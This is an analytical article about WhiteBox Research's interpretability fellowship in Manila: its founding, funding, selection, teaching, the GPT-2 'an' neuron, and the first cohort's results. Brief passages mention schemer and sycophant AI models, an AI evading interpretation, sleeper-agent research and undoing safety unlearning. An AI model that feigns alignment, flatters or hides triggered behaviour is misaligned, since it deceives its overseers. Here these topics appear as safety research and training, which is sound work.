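# Clark Urzo and WhiteBox Research: training interpretability researchers in Southeast Asia

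## Clark Urzo and the 2023 case for a training programme in Manila

Clark Urzo co-founded WhiteBox Research in August 2023 with Brian Tan and Kriz Tahimic. It is a non-profit in Manila that trains newcomers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Their work is AI safety field-building, which means increasing the number and skill of people trying to prevent serious harm from AI systems, rather than doing the research directly. The best-known centres of AI safety research are the San Francisco Bay Area and London. The founders were betting that a small and fairly junior team could train interpretability researchers elsewhere for much less money.

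A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose settings, called weights, come from a training process rather than a programmer's choices. Anyone with the file can read every weight and still not know why the network gives one answer and not another. Mechanistic interpretability tries to find out why. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, define it as explaining networks by uncovering the causal mechanisms underneath their behaviour. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) sets a more ambitious target, a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode (a program written out in near-plain language). The hope for safety is that people who can read a model's computation could check it directly for dangerous behaviour instead of guessing from its outputs.

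Neural networks seem to represent more concepts in a layer than the layer has neurons, so a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call this superposition, and it is one obstacle to interpreting networks. Tahimic was working on a university thesis about reducing it when the three founders first asked for money.

### From virtual reality to alignment research

Urzo summarised his career in *Training Exclusively for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the funding proposal that WhiteBox Research posted in 2023 on Manifund, a website where projects seek money from donors and grantmakers. In 2015 he co-founded Veer, one of the first virtual reality companies in the Philippines. Veer ran promotional events for large local firms in more than 20 cities, but its main product was a virtual crew-training programme certified by the country's Civil Aviation Authority. He was also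 a key organiser of XR Philippines, where he managed hackathons with several dozen teams. In 2018 he won a grant from Pioneer, a programme run by the investor Daniel Gross. He also worked briefly as a machine learning engineer, optimising video compression for the Californian start-up Active Theory.

In 2022 Urzo turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. A small grant from the FTX Regranting Program supported the switch. That winter he joined the virtual workshops of SERI MATS, a programme that pairs aspiring alignment researchers with established ones. He was in John Wentworth's stream, although Joe Collman ran most of it. In 2023 he facilitated AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, and joined a reading group on AI risk. He also reported spending more than 2,000 hours reading rationalist writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky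 and Gwern Branwen.

Urzo's record is more that of an organiser and teacher than of a researcher. The research side consists of workshops, a course and a reading group, and includes no interpretability results. The founders knew this, and they promised in their proposal that Urzo and Tahimic would study extra hours, post their own projects online and try to place in a hackathon before their students did.

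### What the founders asked for

They wanted nine months of pay for 1.9 full-time-equivalent staff. Urzo would lead the training at 0.8 of full time. Tahimic, then a fourth-year computer science student, would work at 0.4 and share the curriculum and teaching with him. Tan would handle marketing, operations and project management at 0.7. In 2018 he had co-founded EA Philippines, the national effective altruism group. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. Callum McDougall, co-founder of the alignment engineering course ARENA, agreed to advise.

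The founders set aside about 70% of their time for finding and training people, 20% for their own study, and 10% for whatever else served the long-term aim of an alignment hub in Southeast Asia. The full plan cost $73,460. A cut-down version, six months at 1.8 full-time equivalents, cost $34,700. Either way, the milestones ran in order:

1. Run an eight-week course for 10 to 15 people, in or near a top university in Metro Manila.
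2. Have the group finish third or better in an interpretability hackathon of the Alignment Jam, a contest series with a new round about every three months, or in something equally credible.
3. Publish three to five posts on a joint research blog, good enough for researchers in the field to endorse.
4. Write up a decisive solution to at least one of the 200 Concrete Open Problems, a list of small unsolved questions in mechanistic interpretability by the researcher Neel Nanda, and then keep such write-ups coming.

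By the end, they wanted at least three people besides themselves who could do serious interpretability research. One test of this was becoming a SERI MATS research fellow in 2024. They also defined failure in advance as recruiting fewer than ten reasonably talented people, or having no more than five finish.

Outsiders could easily check much of this, since hackathon judges, other researchers and selection panels would assess the results. It is also ambitious, given that two of the three founders were still working through Nanda's beginner's guide to the subject when they wrote it.

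The programme's price was low, and a larger sum would have been harder to raise in 2023. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports on eleven months of grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the main funders of small AI safety projects. The fund had raised its bar at the end of 2022, when money for such work shrank, and kept raising it until a peak around September 2023, within weeks of the date by which WhiteBox planned to apply. The report lists a grant of $70,000 from August 2023 that supported one person, Nathaniel Monson, for six months of study towards alignment research. His goals included solving one of Nanda's 200 problems. WhiteBox was asking for about the same sum to get a whole class to that point. The comparison is inexact, because Monson's grant supported the learner while WhiteBox's budget went mainly to the teachers, but the number of people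 WhiteBox planned to train might still have interested a funder.

### One research area instead of a survey

Other early-career programmes, such as BlueDot Impact's AI Safety Fundamentals and EffiSciences' ML4Good, covered many alignment topics. The WhiteBox founders thought that focusing on one narrow area would build deeper expertise, and might in time let them beat larger programmes on both quality and cost. They chose interpretability partly for its tight feedback loops, since a beginner can test a guess about a small model by running some code and soon learn whether it was right. The only earlier interpretability programme they knew of was REMIX, run by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

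In a separate comment on Manifund, Urzo made a general case for training. He argued that alignment papers have to start from existing knowledge, and that each branch has its own entry requirements. Mechanistic interpretability needs parts of linear algebra, the programming language Python, and some skill at explaining a network's behaviour without treating it as a person's. Singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, needs algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of goal-directed systems, needs non-standard decision theory, logic and probability. He expected these requirements to deepen as the field matured, and expected new techniques that would be hard to learn without personal mentoring from a researcher in Berkeley. Because researchers' time is scarce, he argued, someone else should soon take over passing on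 what they know.

That is a decent argument for specialised teaching, and interpretability looks like the easiest subject on Urzo's list to enter. But the argument doesn't show that a specialised programme works better than a broad one. The founders had no figures comparing the two and cited no results from REMIX, so in 2023 the claim was a hypothesis with one known precedent.

Specialising also ties the trainees' prospects to one field. Gaurav Yadav, a community builder who commented on WhiteBox Research's proposal, was 60% sure that interpretability was already slightly saturated. The team's reply did not address this. They could have partly answered him by saying that they had called Nanda's list of problems highly neglected, and that a popular field can easily leave many small problems untouched.

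Yadav seems to have been about right on the state of the field. During the period of their report, Zhang and colleagues made the fund stricter about mechanistic interpretability grants because other funders and employers had entered the field. They called the change mild to moderate and stayed broadly optimistic about the research. By then the fund was backing the field heavily, with at least a dozen of the grants they list mentioning mechanistic interpretability in their stated purpose. The problems still work as exercises, but a WhiteBox graduate who applied to the same fund for a stipend would face a stricter standard than a similar applicant had a year before.

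### Why Manila

The founders argued for Manila mostly on practical grounds. A furnished one-bedroom flat cost $250 to $400 a month, people spoke English, and visa rules were lax. Alignment researchers from abroad could live there far longer on the same grant, and those who could not afford London or Berkeley would have somewhere to go.

The argument from cheap rent and easy visas applies to people moving to Manila, but the programme was for people already there. A student from Quezon City doesn't need an entry visa. When WhiteBox Research applied for more money in 2024, it put local talent first, arguing that Southeast Asia had about 700 million people and barely any other AI safety training, so much of its talent remained untapped. It used cheap rent and easy visas only to explain why Manila suited a hub better than other cities in the region. Making the case for the region before the case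 for the city is sounder. *AI risk hub in Singapore*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar case for a richer city, citing its educated, English-speaking population and its position as a centre of trade, finance and technology, so the need for a hub in Southeast Asia is not enough to justify choosing Manila.

Yadav had a more basic doubt. He had some confidence that another hub would help, but could not reconcile this with the thought that people who want to work on alignment might gain more from visiting Berkeley. Tan posted the team's reply, "written mainly by Clark", which also defended the plan for research sprints and mentoring. The team agreed that visiting Berkeley is worthwhile for anyone with the means, but argued that many potential researchers in Southeast Asia would find the trip costly or difficult, especially with funding short, while Manila was within their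 reach. The team therefore thought it important to have alignment hubs in several regions.

That answer is sufficient for people who can't get to Berkeley, but it doesn't answer Yadav's question for someone who could go to either place. Urzo's own comment about mentoring weakens his case here, because if the newest techniques pass from person to person in Berkeley, trainees in Manila will get them late and second-hand.

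Manila could serve as a first stage, where people learn the basics cheaply before the best of them move on. The milestones fit this reading, since a place at SERI MATS counted as a success. But if the programme succeeds by sending its strongest people away, it is not clear how it would create a hub. *AI risk hub in Singapore* raises the same worry about a brain drain from Singapore to the Bay Area and London. The remedy suggested there was for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, to move to Singapore so that others would have a reason to stay. WhiteBox had no such established organisation to draw on and would have to build one from its own graduates, some of whom would have to stay or come back.

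### The capabilities worry

Another objection concerned what graduates might do with their skills. In AI safety circles, "capabilities" work means making AI systems more powerful, and many people there think it raises the risks they want to reduce. Understanding how a network works internally can help both to reduce those risks and to make systems more powerful. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had faced this problem too. Zhang and colleagues discuss a grant for research on interpreting and steering language models, note that better steering could make AI more commercially attractive and speed up its development, and admit that they often find such cases hard to judge.

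The founders listed this among the ways their project could fail, but thought the risk was small. They believed that a community with open discussion would reason better in the long run than one that imposed beliefs from above, and that the kind of person who would do well in alignment research would eventually accept the safety arguments, given earnestness and patience. They also said they would not support anyone who wanted a non-safety role at a top AI lab or who wanted to do explicit capabilities research, and that they would enforce a policy on infohazards (information that is dangerous to spread) and expel repeat offenders.

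The weak part of the argument is its prediction about people. It may hold for those who become alignment researchers, but the worry was about those who learn the techniques and take a well-paid job elsewhere. Withholding support has little effect on them once the course is over. The 2024 proposal kept the argument almost word for word but loosened the rules. WhiteBox Research now ruled out support for roles it judged harmful, such as capabilities roles at top labs, and no longer mentioned an infohazard policy.

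### Araujo's bet

Renan Araujo was a regrantor on Manifund, meaning a funder had given him a budget to allocate as he saw fit. He had spent a year and a half on Condor Camp, a talent search in Brazil, so he knew the difficulties of building the field far from its centres. He gave WhiteBox Research $12,000 and published his reasoning, including his doubts, under its proposal.

He worried most about access to experienced mentors. He also feared that the team would not find enough talented people, and that the same money might achieve more around existing hubs. As the first of its kind in the region, the programme might create enthusiasm for capabilities instead of safety. The founders were junior, lacked a strong record, and might not manage to run an organisation.

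He funded them anyway. On talent, he replied that any project outside the hubs faces this doubt and that few people had tried. He also argued that the grant would provide information even if the programme disappointed, and that visa limits alone kept many able people away from the hubs. On capabilities, he thought the founders were alert to the danger, and that AI was already so mainstream that one course in Manila would change little. This is a better reply than the founders' own because it doesn't depend on what the trainees turn out to believe. As for the founders' inexperience, he thought no other group seemed to be filling the gap, and running the programme might turn them into the experienced people the region lacked. He had found Tan organised and competent, and said he knew less about Urzo and Tahimic. The first sizeable grant therefore rested largely on confidence in Tan, who handled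 operations, although Urzo was to lead the teaching.

Araujo hoped that others would add at least $23,000, which would cover the minimum version. Four small donations on Manifund brought in another $420. According to Tan, the $12,420 went on staff salaries, mostly for December 2023 and early January 2024, and on running costs until late March.

The Long-Term Future Fund supplied the rest, approving $61,460 in November 2023, during a period when it accepted 19.3% of applications by Zhang and colleagues' count. The fund published a one-line description of the grant and no reasons, so Araujo's comment remains the fullest public account of why anyone backed the project at the start. Together the two grants came to $73,460, exactly the founders' preferred budget, which allowed them to run the nine-month plan.

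## How the first fellowship selected and taught its participants, 2023 to 2024

With nine months of pay secured, the founders expanded the eight-week course from the 2023 proposal into the WhiteBox AI Interpretability Fellowship, a free, part-time programme that ran in person in Manila for five months. The Trials Phase, a training period, ran from 24 February to 11 May 2024. The Proving Ground Phase, three months of guided research, followed from 1 June to 31 August.

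### Choosing 13 people from 53

The team spent about a month on marketing. At the start of 2024 it held an online salon on career planning in the age of AI. About 27 people attended, and four of them later won places. In updates on the Manifund page for the first grant, WhiteBox Research's *1.9 FTE for 9 months to pilot a training program in Manila*, Tan reported that 53 people applied and the team accepted 13, about 25%. The team had aimed to attract 50 applicants and accept 12.

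Applicants went through three stages. The first combined essays with Bongard problems, visual puzzles that the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard devised in the 1960s. Each puzzle has six pictures on the left and six on the right, and the solver must find a rule that fits all the pictures on the left but none on the right.

To take an invented example, suppose each picture contains a closed loop and some dots:

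| Side | Dots inside and outside the loop, picture by picture |
|---|---|
| Left | 1 and 1, 2 and 2, 3 and 3, 1 and 1, 2 and 2, 4 and 4 |
| Right | 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 0 and 3, 4 and 1, 3 and 2, 3 and 1 |

A solver who counts all the dots will find even totals on the left and odd totals in the first five pictures on the right, and may guess that this is the rule. The last picture on the right has four dots, so that guess fails. The solver then has to notice that every picture on the left has as many dots inside the loop as outside it.

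A Bongard problem tests whether someone can form a guess from a few cases and drop it when another case contradicts it. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they try to work out what a neuron responds to from the inputs that activate it. The puzzles also require no knowledge of machine learning, which suits a programme for beginners. But a Bongard problem always has a neat rule, while a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Practice probably also makes people better at solving the puzzles.

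The essays were about two posts on AI alignment. Ajeya Cotra's post distinguishes saints, AI models that share their developers' aims, from sycophants, which merely seek approval, and schemers, which feign good behaviour to pursue their own aims. The other post, by Lee Sharkey, later an adviser to WhiteBox, is about how an AI system might evade attempts to interpret it. A good essay showed that the applicant could follow an argument about AI risk and was willing to put in some hours. It was weaker evidence of what they would do with their training, and by 2024 a chatbot could have drafted much of the essay.

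For the second stage, the team chose coding problems that were tricky to solve even with GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. This was sensible, since anyone could paste an ordinary exercise into a chatbot. The problems tested programming skill and probably some judgement about when to distrust a model's answer, but not whether an applicant would cope with weeks of work on a question that might have no clear answer. Such a test also becomes outdated quickly, because each stronger model makes some of the problems easy.

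The last stage was an unstructured interview, loosely modelled on *Conversations with Tyler*, a podcast in which the economist Tyler Cowen asks guests about whatever interests him. This format can reveal applicants' curiosity and how they handle unexpected questions. But it is a poor way to compare them, since each answers different questions, and interviewers may favour applicants who share their tastes.

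The successful applicants were aged 18 to 26, with an average age of 21. They included a silver medallist from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a 19-year-old who had just raised money for a start-up, a fluent speaker of the constructed language Lojban, and a master's student who had won a gold medal in Taiwan for chemistry research she did at school. The team deliberately chose high potential over experience, and turned down some applicants who knew more machine learning.

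More established programmes expect more of their applicants. ARENA (2026) reports that 571 people applied to its eighth round in London and 27 started. Of the 26 who finished, 12 held or were pursuing doctorates, and the organisers don't regard the course as truly entry-level. The gap between ARENA and WhiteBox was smaller in 2023, when many of ARENA's participants were undergraduates. In 2025, Nanda set a more direct test for people who wanted him to supervise them at MATS, formerly SERI MATS. According to *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, they had to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up.

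A trial piece of research is better evidence of research ability than a puzzle, a coding test or a chat, but requiring one would have excluded many of the people WhiteBox wanted, who had never done research. So the team had to rely on indirect signs. It is hard to know whether the team picked the right 13 applicants, since the other 40 didn't receive the same training.

### Saturdays in class

Fellows committed 10 to 15 hours a week, most of it in an eight-hour session every Saturday. Those who completed the fellowship received an honorarium of PHP 10,000, which WhiteBox Research (2024) put at about $178. The two phases lasted about 24 weeks, or 240 to 360 hours of work, so the honorarium came to about 50 to 75 US cents an hour. A student who depended on paid weekend work would still have lost money by attending.

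The teaching drew on the flipped classroom and mastery learning. In a flipped classroom, students read or watch the material at home and do exercises in class, where a teacher can help when they get stuck. In mastery learning, students get feedback and further attempts at each unit, and move to the next only when they can do the current one.

The founders flipped the classroom so that they would only have to write or collect the lessons once and could then concentrate on helping people with the exercises. They were confident that this would work for a class of 10 to 15 because Urzo had taught classes of more than 40. In February 2024 they took on Kyle Reynoso, a computer science graduate who worked as a machine learning engineer, as a part-time teaching assistant.

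Mastery learning is harder to fit into a programme like this. In its strict form, students take as long as they need on each unit, but a cohort that meets every Saturday and has to finish by 11 May can't wait for its slowest member. Mastery learning also depends on fast feedback. Participants viewed and submitted their exercises through GitHub Classroom, which distributes and collects programming assignments, and nbgrader, a tool for marking work in Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code, text and results). These tools made feedback easier to deliver, but evidently not fast enough, because the team planned to automate more of the checking for the next cohort.

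Some evidence suggests that a fixed weekly session is worthwhile. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) taught ARENA's material on Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne in 2025. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that the 19 people who finished estimated, on average, a 42% chance that they would have completed the ARENA curriculum alone. These estimates may overstate the course's benefit because they came from people who had just enjoyed it. Still, one participant in ARENA's 2026 round similarly said that its main benefit was the structure and motivation to do the work at all.

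TARA also differed from WhiteBox in charging participants a bond of 150 Australian dollars, and those who completed the programme got 165 back. A bond deters people who are likely to drop out, but unlike WhiteBox's payment on completion, it may also deter people who are short of cash.

### Basics first, interpretability later

Choosing inexperienced people changed what the fellowship could teach. In March 2024, four weeks into the Trials Phase, the team wrote that it would probably have to cover more prerequisites than ARENA, and might not cover interpretability in depth until the research phase began in June.

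ARENA's timetable shows how tight WhiteBox's schedule was. O'Rourke and McDougall reported that ARENA's second round, in May and June 2023, had 24 days of teaching before the final projects: five on prerequisites such as neural networks and optimisation, eight on transformers (the type of network behind most language models) and interpretability, seven on reinforcement learning, and four on training at scale. WhiteBox could leave out the last two subjects, but the rest still took ARENA 13 days. When TARA later spread ARENA's lessons over Saturdays and a few hours of private study, it covered about one ARENA day a week. At that pace, the prerequisites and interpretability would have taken about 13 weeks, two more than the Trials Phase allowed, even for a class with ARENA's background.

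Specialising did give the team more time, but they used much of it to teach the basics. Participants learned to use TransformerLens, a standard software library for examining the insides of language models, at a two-day hackathon towards the end of the Trials Phase. Many of them would have started sustained interpretability work in June, when they were also supposed to start research.

O'Rourke and McDougall, by contrast, thought interpretability took up too much of ARENA and wanted to give other branches of AI safety more room. They also suspected that interpretability was popular with newcomers partly because so much teaching material for it already existed. This material was an advantage for a small team in Manila, which could borrow it instead of writing everything itself. O'Rourke and McDougall said the groups that had asked about reusing ARENA's lessons included the prospective organisers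 of an interpretability programme in Southeast Asia. They didn't name the group, but it was very likely WhiteBox, since McDougall was its adviser.

As of September 2025, Nanda advised newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics and then learn by doing research, going back to fill gaps as they appeared. WhiteBox's 11 weeks were part-time and came to between 110 and 165 hours, compared with about 160 in a month of full-time study. Nanda's month includes coding a transformer and learning the main interpretability techniques, but he assumes that readers already know basic Python and some machine learning, while WhiteBox had to start at a more basic level.

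Urzo and Nanda also disagree about prerequisites. Urzo expected them to deepen as the field matured, which is a reason to teach the foundations properly first. Nanda, too, treats linear algebra as essential, but he wants learners to pick up the minimum and discover what else they need by working on a project. His approach probably suits people who can tell when they are missing something. A 19-year-old who has never trained a network may not know whether a strange result comes from the model, a bug or a misunderstanding, so longer preparation seems reasonable for the group WhiteBox chose. However, it left the fellows less time to find out whether they liked research.

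### Open problems as exercises

In the Proving Ground Phase, most fellows were to work on one of Nanda's 200 Concrete Open Problems. The team hoped the problems would be "excellent forcing functions", tasks that make people learn the fundamentals quickly. It did not think the problems were vital to alignment, and it did not expect people so new to the field to produce immediately useful results.

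An open problem has some advantages over a textbook exercise. It has no answer key, so a fellow has to decide what would count as evidence and when to stop. If the fellow solves it, other researchers can use the result. The problem is also small and already stated, so a beginner doesn't have to come up with a research question.

The team also described the problems as its main way of getting early signs that fellows could later contribute to the field. But the number of problems solved is a rough guide to how well the training worked. A fellow who spends three months on a problem and learns why a promising approach fails has had a good exercise, but may have no solution to show. Another might solve an easy problem without learning much.

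Treating the list as practice turned out to be prudent, because its problems have kept more of their value as exercises than as research questions. The list dates from the end of 2022, and many of its questions concern tiny models trained on artificial tasks such as arithmetic. By 2025 Nanda no longer recommended that line of work, because he doubted that further findings would carry over to real models.

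Instead of choosing a problem from the list, fellows could help with a mentor's project, and more advanced fellows could propose their own, provided that the work exercised the fundamentals and they could realistically finish it by the end of August. The team reasoned that promising researchers often have strong opinions about what to work on, and that letting them act on those opinions would keep them motivated. Six of the ten fellows who entered the Proving Ground Phase took a problem from the list.

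### Speed and mentoring

Yadav had also questioned the founders' plan to work on the open problems in research sprints. He suspected that rushing was a bad way to learn, though he was only 45% confident of this. He was also concerned that just one member of the team seemed to have any formal mentoring or experience in interpretability. He thought one person could hardly guide 10 to 15 beginners, and that without more experienced help, mistakes might go uncorrected for a long time.

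The reply, which Urzo mainly wrote, argued for exploring quickly, so that people would find the mistakes and dead ends in a topic as early as possible. He agreed that it made no sense to write papers faster or to grind through open problems like coding puzzles. A fellow might instead break an open question into two dozen smaller ones, each answerable in one sitting, and see how many they could get through in a given time. "Moving around produces information," he wrote. He wanted people to think while coding in the notebook, until going from a question to a test became second nature.

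This is a good answer to the worry about rushing. Nanda's later advice is similar. He tells beginners to maximise the information they gain per unit of time and to work in one- or two-week sprints. He also uses a two-week sprint to decide which candidates in his MATS stream advance to a longer project.

But Urzo's method depends on splitting the large question into useful smaller ones, which is one of the harder things for a beginner to do. Someone can answer 24 small questions in two weeks and find that none of them helped answer the large one. An experienced researcher would often see this in advance, so the case for sprints depends on the quality of the mentoring.

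The founders conceded part of Yadav's point about mentoring. They expected to manage the training phase themselves but thought they would need more help with research. They planned for fellows to mostly ask Urzo and Tahimic, who would consult a research adviser. They had also emailed Nanda and the interpretability researcher Joseph Bloom for advice. Urzo's experience with large classes was less relevant to mentoring research, because a mentor on an open problem doesn't know the answer in advance, as a teacher usually does with an exercise.

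The chain ended in the spring of 2024, when Tahimic left the team. Reynoso, working half-time, took on more of the work, and WhiteBox looked for outside mentors. It asked them to spend about 45 minutes a week on a video call with one or two fellows. In exchange, a fellow could work on open issues in the mentor's own project. Three AI safety researchers, Maheep Chaudhary, Clement Neo and Jonathan Ng, signed up.

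The arrangement suited Urzo's aim of saving researchers' time, because WhiteBox staff taught the basics and the outside researchers came in only for the part that needed them. But 45 minutes a week with a mentor comes to less than ten hours over the 13 weeks of the Proving Ground Phase. Nanda, who selects much more strictly, gives each pair of researchers an hour and a half a week for 12 weeks, or 18 hours. WhiteBox's fellows were less experienced and got about half as much time. For the rest of the week they had each other and their two teachers, Urzo and Reynoso, who were still putting considerable time into learning interpretability themselves.

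## What the first cohort produced in 2024

Ten of the 13 fellows went on to the Proving Ground Phase in June 2024. WhiteBox Research wanted at least seven to complete the research phase. In 2023, the founders had decided that they would consider the project a failure if five or fewer people finished.

The six fellows who took problems from Nanda's list each worked alone. Two others interned at Apart Research, which runs AI safety hackathons and helps newcomers into research, on a project about catastrophic cybersecurity risks. The last two worked together on sleeper agents, models that behave normally until a trigger sets off a hidden behaviour. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks designed to separate the concepts that a model represents with the same neurons.

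### What the fellows said about the training

After the Trials Phase, the team asked participants how likely they were to recommend it. Ten of the 13 answered, and their average rating was 9.5 out of 10. The team also reported a net promoter score of +89.

A net promoter score is the percentage of people who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or below. With ten respondents, each person is 10% of the total, so the score has to be a multiple of ten and +89 is impossible. Nine respondents would produce +89 if eight answered 9 or 10 and one answered 7 or 8. But nine whole-number answers can't average 9.5, because a total of 85 gives 9.4 and 86 gives 9.6. Perhaps the team included a late reply in one figure but not the other. The error hardly matters, since ten similar answers would have given +90.

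The three missing answers matter more, because if those people had rated the training 5 on average, the class average would have been about 8.5, the team's target for the fellowship.

Participants also rated their interest in becoming an AI interpretability or safety researcher. The average rose from "neutral" before the training to "interested" after it. The survey defined "interested" as having this among one's top three career plans. The neutral starting average is a little surprising for people who had applied to an interpretability fellowship. The team had evidently reached some people who weren't already set on the field, and a course can change their plans more than those of committed applicants.

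These answers are decent evidence that the fellows enjoyed the training and would recommend it to friends, which is useful to a small programme that recruits partly by word of mouth. They don't measure whether anyone could do research, and they are weaker evidence that the training changed anyone's career. Some fellows might have become more interested in AI anyway that spring, and people who have just spent 11 Saturdays with their teachers may want to please them. Asking the 40 rejected applicants the same question in February and May would have given only a rough comparison, because the team had picked the fellows partly for their motivation.

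### Finding the neuron behind one word

At the two-day hackathon in the Trials Phase, the winning group of fellows repeated an existing project, *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*, and used its methods to look for the parts of a model that predict "has" or "have". They called their report "We has an neuron".

The original project started from a puzzle about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. GPT-2 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the next word, even though the right choice depends on whether that word starts with a vowel.

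The researchers first needed a prompt that would make the model predict "an", which was surprisingly hard to find. They gave up on the smallest version of GPT-2 and moved to GPT-2 Large. In the first sentence of their final prompt, the speaker picks a pear from a pear tree, and the second sentence breaks off at "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a 64% chance of coming next.

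GPT-2 processes text in layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a set of neurons that processes one position at a time. Both add their output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes its scores for the next token from the final total. The researchers used a technique called the logit lens to compute these scores after each layer and track how far "an" scored above "a". The lead jumped after the MLP in layer 31.

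To test whether that layer caused the choice, they used activation patching. They changed "apple" to "lemon", which made the model prefer "a". Then they ran the lemon prompt again, but replaced one layer's output with the output they had saved from the apple prompt, and measured how much of the preference for "an" came back:

share recovered = (patched gap − lemon gap) ÷ (apple gap − lemon gap)

The gap is the score for "an" minus the score for "a". For example, if the gap were +2 for apple and −2 for lemon, a patch that brought it to 0 would recover half the difference. Among the MLPs, those in layers 0 and 31 stood out. Layer 0 matters for almost everything GPT-2 does, so the researchers concentrated on layer 31, where patching recovered 49%.

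Neurons in the same MLP don't feed into one another, so the researchers could patch them one at a time. Patching neuron 892 alone recovered 50%, slightly more than patching the whole layer, so on this prompt the layer's other neurons together added nothing.

A neuron that matters for one sentence about apples might do something else in other contexts, so the researchers ran about 10 million tokens of varied text through the model. The more active the neuron was, the more often the model's top prediction was "an", and at the highest activations the top prediction was always "an".

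They also checked the neuron's output weights. A neuron with activation *a* and output weights *w* adds *a* × *w* to the residual stream. If *u* is the vector the model uses to score a token, the neuron changes that token's score by roughly *a* × (*w* · *u*), provided later layers don't interfere. For neuron 892, *w* · *u* was larger for "an" than for any other token, so the neuron seems to raise the score for "an" directly.

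This explains the last step better than the earlier ones. The patching results suggested that attention in layer 26 brings information about "apple" to the word "picked", but the researchers still couldn't fully explain how GPT-2 predicts "an". They also weren't sure why patching layer 31 recovered only half of the gap when the logit lens made that layer look decisive. They guessed that a later layer makes "a" more likely again.

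Few neurons are as clear-cut as neuron 892. When the researchers picked out a neuron for "though", it also predicted "however". In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee et al. (2024) compared five models trained from different random starting points and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently activated on the same inputs in different models. Those neurons usually had clear interpretations, and some made the next token more or less likely to come from a particular set. Neuron 892 therefore probably belongs to a real class of neurons, but it is an unusually easy case for a beginner to learn from. Researchers have kept looking for such cases, and *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in GPT-2 Small that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

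The method also applies to "has" and "have", where the choice depends on a subject that is usually already in the text. Two prompts could be identical except that one has "the girl" and the other "the girls". The researcher would then need harder sentences, such as one beginning "the keys to the cabinet", to check that a neuron responds to the subject rather than the nearest noun.

Repeating this work in two days was a good result for people who were only then learning TransformerLens. It was also much easier than the original work, because the fellows had a published method, the code and a known answer to check against, while the original researchers had to find the question and the method themselves. The original researchers also began at a hackathon, run by Apart Research. Their entry was clementneo's *We Discovered An Neuron*, and clementneo is almost certainly the Clement Neo who later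 mentored WhiteBox fellows.

### Two placings and five invitations

The founders' 2023 plan called for third place or better in an interpretability hackathon, or in something equally credible. WhiteBox people placed in two Apart Research hackathons in May 2024:

| | AI and Democracy Hackathon, 3–6 May | AI Security Evaluation Hackathon, 25–27 May |
|---|---|---|
| Place and prize | First, $1,000 | Third, $300 |
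| Project | "Beyond Refusal: Scrubbing Hazards from Open-Source Models" | "Say No to Mass Destruction: Benchmarking Refusals to Answer Dangerous Questions" |
| Team | Kyle Reynoso (staff), Ivan Enclonar (fellow), Lexley Villasis | Four fellows, with Reynoso advising |

"Beyond Refusal" examined how well a safety method holds up when someone tries to undo it. The method trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge instead of only refusing to share it. Nina Rimsky, one of the hackathon's judges, found the experiments interesting and suggested similar ones on other forgetting techniques. The hackathon drew 23 final entries. The third-place project was a benchmark, a standard set of questions for measuring how reliably models refuse dangerous requests.

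The third-place finish is better evidence that the fellowship worked than the first-place finish. Only one of the three winners in early May was a fellow, and another, Reynoso, was a machine learning engineer who taught the course. At the end of May, two weeks after their training finished, four fellows did the work and Reynoso advised. However, their project measured a model's behaviour without examining its internals, and needed little of the interpretability the fellowship specialised in. The team arguably met its milestone under the clause about equally credible contests.

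Apart invited all five fellows from these teams to join Apart Lab, its research fellowship, probably after the Proving Ground Phase. Five out of 13 is a high share for a class of beginners. But Apart also ran both contests and hosted the two interns, so nearly all the outside recognition the cohort had received by July 2024 came from Apart. A place at MATS or a conference paper would have been a more independent check.

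### What the team expected next

In mid-2024 the team published probabilities of meeting its next goals. Each was a plain average of three people's estimates (linear opinion pooling with equal weights), so readers can't tell from it how far the three disagreed. Estimates of 40%, 50% and 72%, for example, would give the same 54% forecast as three estimates of 54%.

For each 2024 goal the team also set a follow-up for January to May 2025, and estimated its probability on the assumption that the first goal had been met. Multiplying the two gives the chance of meeting both:

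| Goal | 2024 | 2025, if the 2024 goal was met | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open problems solved or substantially advanced | At least 4 by the end of September: 54% | At least 8 more: 55% | 30% |
| Fellows accepted into a research fellowship, role or grant of at least half time | At least 1: 75% | At least 2 more: 65% | 49% |
| Fellows spending 10 hours a week on alignment study or interpretability projects | At least 4: 79% | At least 4 more: 89% | 70% |

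The products are approximate because the product of averages can differ from the average of each person's products. They also leave out the chance of missing a 2024 goal but still reaching the 2025 one. Even so, the team seems to have thought it was more likely than not to miss at least one of its two open-problem targets.

Substantial progress on a problem meant a paper, post or demonstration at least as rigorous as *We Found An Neuron in GPT-2*. This standard is clear and fairly high for a first project, since that post backed its main finding with patching, a large dataset and the model's weights. Six fellows were working on problems from the list. If their chances of success were equal and independent, each would need about a 60% chance for there to be a 54% probability that at least four succeeded. That seems optimistic for beginners working part-time for three months with less than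 an hour of mentoring a week.

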